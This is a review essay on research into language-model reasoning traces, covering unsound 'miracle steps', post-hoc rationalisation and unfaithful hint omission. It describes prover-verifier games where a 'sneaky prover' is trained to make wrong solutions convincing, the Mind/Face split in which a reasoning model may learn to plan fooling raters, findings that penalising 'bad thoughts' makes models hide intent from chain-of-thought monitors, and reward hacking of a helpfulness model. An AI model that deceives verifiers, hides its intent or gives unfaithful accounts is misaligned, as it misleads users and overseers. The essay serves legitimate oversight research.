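Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 contained a false step. The count included any false claim, even one in a line of thought that the model later dropped, so a false step didn't always undermine the argument. These steps were hard to find. Physicists and a separate review by two AI models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one only about half the time.

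Mang, Chen and colleagues sorted faults of this kind by how a model gets away with them. Their 2025 paper, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for right answers only. They found 131 cases of six types:

- In 34 cases the model used a rule without checking that it applied, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero.
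- In 22 the numbers happened to work out, as when somebody cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4.
- In 21 it tried a few examples and declared the result true in general.
- In 21 the right result appeared with no valid derivation, which they call a "miracle step".
- In 18 it made a convenient assumption, for example that a triangle was equilateral.
- In 15 it made an error that didn't matter, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asked for the absolute value.

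The cyclist's justification contains a miracle step. To find out where such steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. For comparison, 64 random guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during its earlier training. A reward for right answers reinforces such recall as much as it reinforces reasoning.

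Larger models made the same kinds of mistake less often. On 32 questions where the small model's correct answers had all come from unsound reasoning, GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 correct answers, compared with 12 of 25 for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. These shares would be lower on ordinary questions, because the 32 were unusually likely to produce unsound reasoning.

Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward for the whole solution, which a second model scored against a list of requirements for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition, the model found a sound solution to 62.6% of the problems, up from 26.7% when trained with the answer-only reward. On another 21.3%, it reached the right answer but never by sound reasoning.

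### Using the answer to find false steps

Keeping or discarding whole traces is a crude way to separate good reasoning from bad. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that traces mix correct and incorrect steps whether their final answers are right or wrong, so discarding traces with wrong answers also discards good steps. Kim and colleagues instead use the right answer to estimate which steps in a trace are true.

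Let v be a list that marks each step in trace z as true or false. By Bayes' rule,

P(v | x, z, y*) ∝ P(v | x, z) P(y* | x, z, v).

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a step being true or false. If it gives the right answer a probability of 20% when the step is marked true and 80% when it is marked false, then given the right answer, the step is 80% likely to be false. A trace of 13 steps has 8,192 possible lists of marks, so the method searches for a good one by changing one mark at a time. It accepts or rejects each change using the Metropolis rule that TRICE uses for traces.

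With an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the search marked 94.5% of steps correctly in logic puzzles about imaginary creatures. The best alternative, asking the model directly, marked 69.2% correctly. On GSM8K, the figures were 75.1% and 69.5%. Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict the marks without seeing the answer. On puzzles longer than those it was trained on, reversing the statements it marked false raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 81%.

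They had put most of the errors into the traces themselves, and these errors often changed the conclusion. The formula is less useful for a faulty step in a trace that still reaches the right answer. If the answer is equally probable whether the step is true or false, knowing the answer does not change the estimate of whether the step is true.

Yeadon and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions. Telling the models the right answer raised the share of errors they detected by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong answers, but made no clear difference in solutions with right answers (−8 points, 95% interval −20 to +3).

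The researchers then gave seven of the models false information about the answer. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer. When given a flawless solution and told that a different, wrong answer was correct, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, the model placed the error in the middle of the solution, apparently because it had assumed the solution was wrong and then found a fault to justify that.

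### Traces written with the answer in view

Developers have many questions with good answers but no written reasoning, so they often show a model the question and answer and ask for the steps in between, as STaR does after a failed attempt. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the reasoning trace and a student model trained on it in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. The student learns from traces sampled from P(z | x, y), where x is the question, y the answer and z the trace, but has to reason without y.

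They measure the influence of the visible answer, which they call anchoring, in three ways.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the trace. Words already in the question don't count, and rarer words count more.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much easier the trace is to predict for a model that can see the answer. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, it is the average over all tokens of

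H(next token | x, trace so far) − H(next token | x, y, trace so far).

At step 3 of the cyclist's justification, a model that isn't given the answer might assign equal probability to 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, an entropy of 2 bits. A model that is given the answer would put almost all its probability on 8, so the difference in entropy is about 2 bits. In the derivation, "24 ÷ 3 =" leaves little uncertainty for either model, so the difference is small.

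*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much of the answer a reader could recover from the trace. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, it is

[ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / −ℓ(y | x), limited to values between 0 and 1.

If the trace raises ℓ from −2 to −0.5 bits, the score is 0.75. Sound reasoning also makes the answer more predictable, so a high score isn't a fault in itself.

An obvious precaution is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this instruction and a more threatening version with a neutral request for reasoning. The table shows scores on a common scale for 5,000 traces from each of these methods and from their own, which starts from a skeleton.

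| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Threatening version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to avoid the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring. The researchers compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind. This explanation is a guess, since they measured the model's predictions and not its internal workings. An earlier measure of theirs, of how evenly a trace spreads its information, gave a less consistent result. After calibration, it was 10.9 for the neutral request, 10.7 for the simple instruction and 11.5 for the threatening one.

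### Planning the steps before writing them

In the skeleton method, the model first writes a plan. Each step has one of eight labels, such as "planning", "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack", and a short description without any results. For the cyclist, the model might plan to find the time for each leg, add the times, and divide the total distance by the total time. It then writes the full trace from the plan. A plan for the justification would have to include something like "lower the average by the right amount", which makes the missing step easier to see.

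The answer stays visible throughout, so the method reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it. Models also sometimes left out labels or put results in the plan. The researchers therefore trained a teacher model to write skeletons and traces reliably, then trained the student models on its output.

They generated traces for 100,000 user requests with reference answers from a strong model, then trained four student models. The results for Qwen3-8B were typical. ArenaHard tests open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

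| Traces used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral request | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Threatening version | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton from trained teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

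Skeletons gave the best results on every test, but even the best student did far worse on AIME than the model had before training. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to both a lack of competition mathematics in the training data and a habit of linear, confident reasoning learned from traces written with the answer visible. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it has no AIME result for a student trained on the same requests with traces written without the answer.

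Traces written with and without the answer visible were compared on ArenaHard with 16,000 requests. Traces written without the answer scored 45.2, and neutral traces written with it scored 44.0. With a different teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer therefore lowered scores by only one or two points on open-ended requests. Skeletons scored higher than both, at 48.2 and 39.6 in the two setups, and skeletons from the trained teacher reached 55.1 and 44.0. Part of this further gain may come from the teacher's extra training.

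### Models trained to rationalise

Measures like these are hard to validate because nobody knows for certain which ordinary traces are rationalisations. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a 7-billion-parameter model to have known faults. They used three kinds of puzzle that a similar model rarely solved without a trace and nearly always solved with one.

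One version of the model learned to write a reasoning trace when its prompt already contained the answer. A second wrote its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. A third wrote about an unrelated puzzle, then gave the right answer to the original one. A healthy version learned from ordinary traces.

Their three measures compare p, the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, with p′, the probability after a change to the trace. *Necessity* removes the trace and calculates

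(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

If removing the trace lowers the probability from 90% to 10%, necessity is 0.91. If the probability falls only to 88%, necessity is 0.10, which suggests that the model didn't need the trace. *Paraphrasability* measures the effect of rewording the trace, which should harm only a model that relies on a code in the wording. *Substantivity* measures the effect of replacing the trace with an irrelevant one of the same length, which should make little difference if the model doesn't use the trace's content.

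The researchers measured the gap between each faulty model and the original using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On all three puzzles, necessity increasingly separated the post-hoc model from the original as training went on. Substantivity did the same for the model with irrelevant traces. Paraphrasability distinguished the model with coded traces, but on one puzzle the gap was largest early in training and then shrank.

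The post-hoc test was easy because the model's prompt still contained the answer after the researchers removed the trace, and the model could copy it. Low necessity was almost guaranteed, so the result doesn't show that the measure would catch a model that had settled on an answer by itself. Liu and colleagues also trained the post-hoc model on the same verified traces as the healthy one, which means a trace can be post-hoc and still contain sound steps. A model may also need its trace to reach an answer even though the trace contains a false step, so necessity can't replace a check of the steps.

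### Textbooks are written backwards too

Some of the evidence supports training models on explanations written with the answer already known. In the variational reasoning experiments, a proposer that saw the answer produced much more useful traces than one that didn't. Similarly, students learn from textbook solutions even though the writers usually knew the answer beforehand.

In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) asked 13 models to state an answer immediately and then justify it. Accuracy was higher than with a plain request for the answer in 85% of 117 combinations of model and test. The justification came too late to affect the answer, so the researchers attribute the gain to the instruction to justify it. They then trained ten models to predict justifications, without training them on the answers, and direct answers improved in 91% of cases.

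Learning to explain an answer can therefore help a model produce one. But Sin and colleagues mainly compared their method with answering directly, not with reasoning first, and many of the gains were small. With the instruction alone, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rose from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K. DeepMind's older model of the same size, trained on human solutions, got 58.9% right with one attempt per problem when it wrote the steps before the answer.

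The comparison with textbooks holds best for solutions like the cyclist's derivation. Its author may have known the answer was 8, but a reader who doesn't know it can still get from each line to the next. In the justification, that reader gets stuck at step 3. A good textbook contains few such gaps because authors and editors look for them, but a filter that checks only the final answer lets them through.

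Even a sound textbook solution leaves out how its author found the method, including the attempts that failed. Students make up for this by doing exercises without looking at the answers. A model trained only on traces written with the answer visible gets no such practice, so it may learn to carry out a method without learning how to choose one.

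## Experiments: one model to find the answer and another to write it up

Dividing the work between two models lets one of them, the solver, practise finding answers without seeing them first. Developers train the solver only to get the right answer. They give its result to a second model, the writer, which they train only to present that result as a human would, or in a form that a human can check. The solver can then use methods that no person would use, and the writer doesn't have to be good at solving problems.

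### What the solver passes to the writer

Kim and Lee (2026) give an example from primary-school mathematics in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? Before training, their solver answered 126, which is only today's figure. After reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, it multiplied 42 by 3, added yesterday's 42 and answered 168.

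The writer, called a translator, receives the problem, the solver's working and the answer 168. It is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning and answer, explain each step so that a person can check it, and end with the answer. If the solver had first tried approaches that failed, the writer could leave them out.

An imitation objective would train the writer to produce what people write when they reach the solver's answer. If a perfect imitator received only the question x and the solver's answer y, it would sample its write-up from P(z | x, y), which is the posterior over traces again. On the card puzzle, the answer "not necessarily" would lead it to write one of the forty successful essays, a quarter of which are unsound. If the solver wrongly answered that Mary has an ace, the writer would produce one of the other sixty. Giving the writer the solver's working as well should help, as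 long as training makes the writer follow it.

Kim and Lee instead reward the writer model for write-ups that are easy to check. They took this aim from an OpenAI experiment in which a single model had to both find the answer and write it up.

### A game between provers and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics, rewarding only right answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

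The researchers then tried a game with three roles.

- The helpful prover tries to write right solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely a solution is to be right.

One large model plays both provers, and its prompt tells it which one to be. Each round of training has two phases.

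1. The developers train a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They train a new prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.

Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the mixture of solutions in the verifier's training data changes between rounds. An answer key determines which solutions are right.

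The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for its group. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 2 above the average earns 2 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, it earns 2 if it is wrong and loses 2 if it is right. In either role, any solution at or below the average loses 1, whether it is right or wrong. A wrong solution from the helpful prover that scores 0.5 above the average therefore loses only 0.5, while a right one that the verifier scores below the average loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, to prioritize being convincing over being right.

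A stricter reward, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit its prover's role, worked less well. Under it, the two provers seem to have developed different styles, so a verifier could learn to recognise the style without learning to find mistakes. With the less strict reward, their styles became harder to tell apart over the rounds.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem from the fourth round, Tom and Jerry are painting rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, and they split the bill. The sneaky prover correctly added the areas to get 1,150. It then wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons, and charged each of them $100. The true quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. (Not every late mistake was this subtle. In another solution from the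 same round, November had 11 days.)

### Why the verifier has to be weak

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. They prove that, if the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first exists if and only if both conditions can hold.

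Neither condition requires the argument to be readable. A verifier that could solve every problem by itself would meet both conditions by looking only at the final answer, and the prover could write nonsense everywhere else. So the pressure to write clearly has to come from the verifier's limitations.

The experiments fit this. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by training compute, training became unstable. One solution from that run contained repeated promises to define some useful concepts, then gave a father's age in dollars. Verifiers about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover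 worked best, though the researchers didn't tune the settings separately for every size.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them and counted the training steps before an attack succeeded. After the first round, none of these attacks fooled a verifier 100 times smaller than the prover within 8,000 steps. These tests can't cover every possible attack, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that their version of the game has important theoretical limitations.

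### Checking solutions in 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions too. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. The study collected 15,983 judgements.

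The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They became slower and less accurate with the model trained only for right answers, especially on questions it couldn't reliably solve. With the helpful prover, they improved from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems.

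Training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check. This is the paper's most important result, and it surprised the researchers. But the study measured only quick checking of easy problems, and it left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third in each round. The finding that people had more trouble with the sneaky prover's later solutions comes from a pilot study with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

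Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They thought their estimate of it might be too pessimistic because their model had to solve each problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to reason as accurately as possible and a second to turn its reasoning into a clear justification.

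### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee tested that suggestion. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, to solve primary-school problems, then kept it fixed. They trained a second copy as the translator and used a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the verifier.

Like the prover, the translator has a helpful and a sneaky role. The helpful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and make it convincing. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and must argue for a different one. Kim and Lee also redefined completeness to require that the verifier accept the translator's work when the answer is right, without requiring the answer to always be right. They prove that at any equilibrium of their game, the translator keeps the solver's answers and its write-ups are checkable.

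| Model | Right answers on 1,024 test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| One model with both jobs | 22.3 |

The translator lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of one problem. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is unsurprising because its instructions included that answer and told it to end with it.

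The comparison with one model doing both jobs is less reliable. That model scored 22.3%, far below the solver's 57.0%, and this loss is much bigger than in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm than OpenAI did, and they stopped training this model after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. They also point out that it had no separate reasoning to work from before it wrote its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss.

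The experiments didn't test whether people found the write-ups easier to check. The paper reports that the translator's output became shorter and better organised, but its example is discouraging. In the first version of the library solution, the translator added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, it left out the addition and wrote only that the library lent 42 books yesterday, that it lent 3 × 42 = 126 today, and that the answer was 168. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave 126 as the answer. A reader who followed the steps would find more support for 126, the wrong answer, than for 168.

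One example can't show how often this happens. But only the verifier's score rewards the translator for writing steps that lead to the answer. The verifier was trained on labels that depended only on final answers, and it may have been able to add 42 and 126 without help. The translator loses no reward for omitting a step if the verifier can fill it in.

The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of its answers in this experiment. Kim and Lee tried to discourage it from making them persuasive. When the solver is wrong, a write-up that scores above its group's average loses more the further above it is, measured in standard deviations. But in a group of four, that distance can't exceed about 1.7, while a write-up below the average always loses 2. The translator therefore still does better when the verifier scores its defence of a wrong answer above the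 average. In ordinary use, it couldn't make wrong answers less persuasive anyway, because it wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

### A reasoning model behind a presenting model

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a similar split for a different purpose, to keep a model's reasoning honest enough for developers to learn from it. He called the reasoning model the Shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the presenting model the Face. Other researchers have since used the names Mind and Face.

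The reasoning model works through the request at length and reaches a conclusion. The presenting model reads all of this and writes the reply the user sees. Raters score only the reply. The reasoning model is rewarded when its reasoning helps the pair score well, and the presenting model for turning that reasoning into something raters like.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and raters prefer confident replies. The reasoning model writes that it doesn't know and that 1931 is a reasonable guess. The presenting model writes that the bridge opened in 1931. If one model did both jobs, training it to sound confident would also change the weights that produce its reasoning, and it might stop admitting to guesses there too. With two models, the presenting model can learn to leave out the admission that the date is a guess, so the reasoning model doesn't have to. The user still gets an overconfident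 reply, but a developer who reads the reasoning can see that it was a guess.

OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* supports keeping such pressure off the reasoning. It reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of its misbehaviour but does make the model hide its intent, and it recommends against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring a separate translator.

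One objection to using two models is that a company has to keep both sets of weights in memory, and the presenting model has to process the whole reasoning trace before it can write anything. Adding the second model should at most double the computation, since the company could run both models at every step and use whichever output it needed. In one preliminary test with two models of the same size, training took 30% longer for the same number of episodes. The researchers hadn't tried to make it efficient, and a smaller presenting model would probably reduce the overhead. The overhead would also be smaller for AI companies that already use a second model to summarise reasoning for users.

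Leakage is harder to deal with. If one set of weights produces both the reasoning and the reply, training the reply can also change the reasoning, even if raters never see the reasoning. The same researchers found that this happens easily, though at least one supporter of the idea had hoped the effect would be negligible. OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment may be another example. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected this was because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover.

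Using separate weights closes that route, but Demski, who proposed labelling training text by author and date, pointed out that the reasoning model still earns reward for helping the presenting model. If raters can be fooled, it may learn to plan openly how to fool them. Developers could read those plans, which is the purpose of the scheme. But if they later discarded the presenting model and trained the reasoning model to behave well, this training might remove only some of what the model had learned about deception and teach it to hide the rest.

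One option is to train only the presenting model and leave the reasoning model unchanged, as Kim and Lee did with their solver. This closes both routes, but it also prevents the reasoning model from learning from how people respond to the replies. Another option is to use a fairly weak presenting model, one that can't work out a deception for itself. Demski answered that the two models have to be judged together, because the presenting model doesn't need to invent a clever plan if it can read one from the reasoning model.

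He considered the split a good scientific experiment but a poor safety measure for deployed models. Developers would have to avoid training against the deception they found in the reasoning, or they would lose their means of finding it. He also expected commercial pressure to make companies excuse what they saw. But he compared the readable reasoning to a child's diary, which may reveal things the parents would otherwise never learn, as long as the child doesn't expect them to read it.

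Kokotajlo's scheme can also include a paraphraser, a third model that rewords the reasoning. This should remove patterns of wording that the reasoning model might otherwise learn because they help it reach an answer, even though they mean nothing to a person. Rewarding the model for readable text wouldn't prevent this, because readable text can still contain such patterns. Demski noted that the paraphraser would need to know many ways of saying the same thing, and that the text must not be able to steer it. A comment on his post *o1 is a bad idea* places models with long chains of thought and protections like these second in a list of ways to build AI systems, after models with only light further training and a lot of surrounding software.

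### Sound arguments for answers reached another way

The writer may explain an answer differently from how the solver found it. For example, the problem might be to decide whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The solver tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until the claim fails at 40. The writer explains that 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, so adding 41 gives 41 × 41, which isn't prime. A person might well have found the answer that way, although the solver didn't.

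This is a post-hoc rationalisation, but it does no harm because the argument settles the question by itself, and a reader can check every line without trusting either model. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish between explaining how a model reasoned and showing that its solution is right, and consider the second more important when the stakes are high. A student learning to look for counterexamples would get the wrong idea about how the solver found this one, but she wouldn't come to believe anything false about prime numbers.

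The same separation can mislead readers when the argument doesn't settle the question. Suppose a couple asks whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage. The solver recommends one because people rated cautious-sounding advice higher during its training. The writer explains that a fixed rate will keep their payments predictable and protect them if interest rates rise. Both points are true, but the writer could have made an equally good case for a variable rate, which often starts lower and may be cheaper to leave early.

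If the writer can defend either recommendation equally well, its defence is no evidence for the one it defends. By Bayes' rule, the couple should be as confident as if the solver had named an option without explaining it. They will probably be more confident, because they have read two good reasons. They also can't object to the solver's real reason, which they might have rejected if they had known it.

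Many cases fall between the proof and the mortgage. A proof may be too long for its reader to check, so she has to trust the writer, like a contractor with 45 seconds. In other cases the solver's grounds can't be put into words. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. A writer that had to justify such an answer might point to the shape of the nose, whether or not the solver had used it. Imitative generalisation has a similar difficulty, because it involves putting what a network has learned into a written guide.

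Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, which is a much weaker condition than reporting the considerations that produced the answer. A translator could replace all the solver's reasons with better-sounding ones and still count as faithful. The instructions in their experiment ask for the same reasoning, but the only check on that is the verifier, which never sees the solver's working.

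For advice, developers could add a reward for reporting the solver's grounds and compare each write-up with the solver's trace. This relies on the trace showing how the solver reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites tests in which researchers gave reasoning models hints and checked whether the models acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models often commit to an answer early and that much of the reasoning after that point doesn't contribute to it. These findings concern particular models and kinds of question. But if a hint decided the solver's answer and the trace doesn't mention it, even a writer that reports the trace perfectly will give the couple the wrong reasons.

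## Observation: reasoning models trained at scale

Companies increasingly train their strongest models with correctness rewards, and most of the evidence about how this affects human-like reasoning comes from those companies. They usually change the data, the rewards and the length of training together, so their reports can show how the reasoning changed but not what caused it to change.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best documented case. Its developers published the rewards, many of the settings and the scores at each stage. They also let outside scientists examine the models for publication in *Nature*, which is rare for an AI company, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

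### R1-Zero: rewards for correctness and format

DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict web pages and e-books. The researchers didn't deliberately add machine-written text, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. So the model had learned to predict some machine-written text as well as human writing before reinforcement learning began.

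To train R1-Zero, the researchers asked the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They gave equal weight to rewards for the right answer and for using the markers, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

The traces grew longer, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach. The researchers counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one trace, the model interrupted its algebra with "wait", announced an "aha moment"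 and went back to the original equation.

DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But longer traces would contain more of these words even if the model reflected at the same rate per page. The researchers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became common, so the higher limit may explain some of the increase.

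R1-Zero's traces may be closer to human thinking than published solutions are in one way, because they include reflection and verification. DeepSeek notes that human-written answers, like textbook solutions, often leave these steps out. But R1-Zero also switched between English and Chinese partway through an argument, which a person writing in English doesn't usually do. DeepSeek suggests this happened because the model's original training text was mostly in those two languages. The correctness reward didn't penalize the switching.

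### Making R1 readable

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

1. The researchers collected R1-Zero's traces for thousands of questions, kept readable ones with right answers, and turned them into conversational examples. They fine-tuned the original predictor on these.
2. They trained the resulting model by reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They sampled new traces and kept about 600,000 that reached the right answer. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned the original predictor again on the whole collection.
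4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the first stage, people rewrote some traces in a natural style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had given only an answer after its reasoning, so another model wrote a short solution from each trace. DeepSeek instructed this model to add no new reasoning and not to try to solve the question itself. This resembles the division between a solver and a writer, except that DeepSeek then trained a single model to do both.

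The third stage trains R1 on R1-like reasoning, conditioning on both a correct answer and a readable trace. For readability, the researchers removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

DeepSeek says it chose the human style mainly for commercial reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It attributes the vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and not to human-like intelligence, so R1's "I" and conversational asides are not evidence that it reasons as a person does.

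The table shows scores on two mathematics competitions (the American AIME and the Chinese CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), instruction-following (IF-Eval) and open-ended requests (ArenaHard).

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
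| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After the first stage, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes these drops to the small number of examples. Later training raised the AIME score above R1-Zero's, but the finished R1 still scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and four points lower on GPQA.

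One explanation is that human-like examples steered the model away from some effective methods. DeepSeek's researchers allow for this when they write that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors". But R1's data, rewards and amount of training also differed from R1-Zero's, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap, if any, comes from the human style.

### The price of keeping to one language

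The language reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. If the question is in English, a trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words gets a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, writing a tenth of the trace in Chinese increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

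This is a much stronger incentive than R1's tiny KL penalty. If all 16 attempts at a question are right and correctly formatted, only the language reward differs between them, so it determines which ones training makes more likely.

To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages when trained without the reward, while with it the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. This is the only controlled comparison DeepSeek reports for the language reward, and the model was far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The small drop in performance also came from rewarding only the choice of language, since a trace written entirely in English earns the full language reward even if its steps are false or irrelevant.

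In the second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them taught the model to exploit them. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

### Readable traces and faithful ones

A model can write a clear trace that leaves out what determined its answer. The hint tests mentioned earlier check for such omissions. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question, then switch to C when the prompt includes a note that an expert chose C. If the new trace gives reasons for C but doesn't mention the note, it is unfaithful in at least that respect.

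DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the hint in 61% of cases, although DeepSeek had worked hard to make its traces readable. This figure is probably weak evidence about hard problems, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing any steps but may need to write out a long calculation to complete it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures a related property, monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving the user. The monitor is usually another model that reads the trace. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because a trace can omit many of the model's reasons and still give the monitor enough information to predict correctly.

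OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading the traces of its replies also helped with monitoring.

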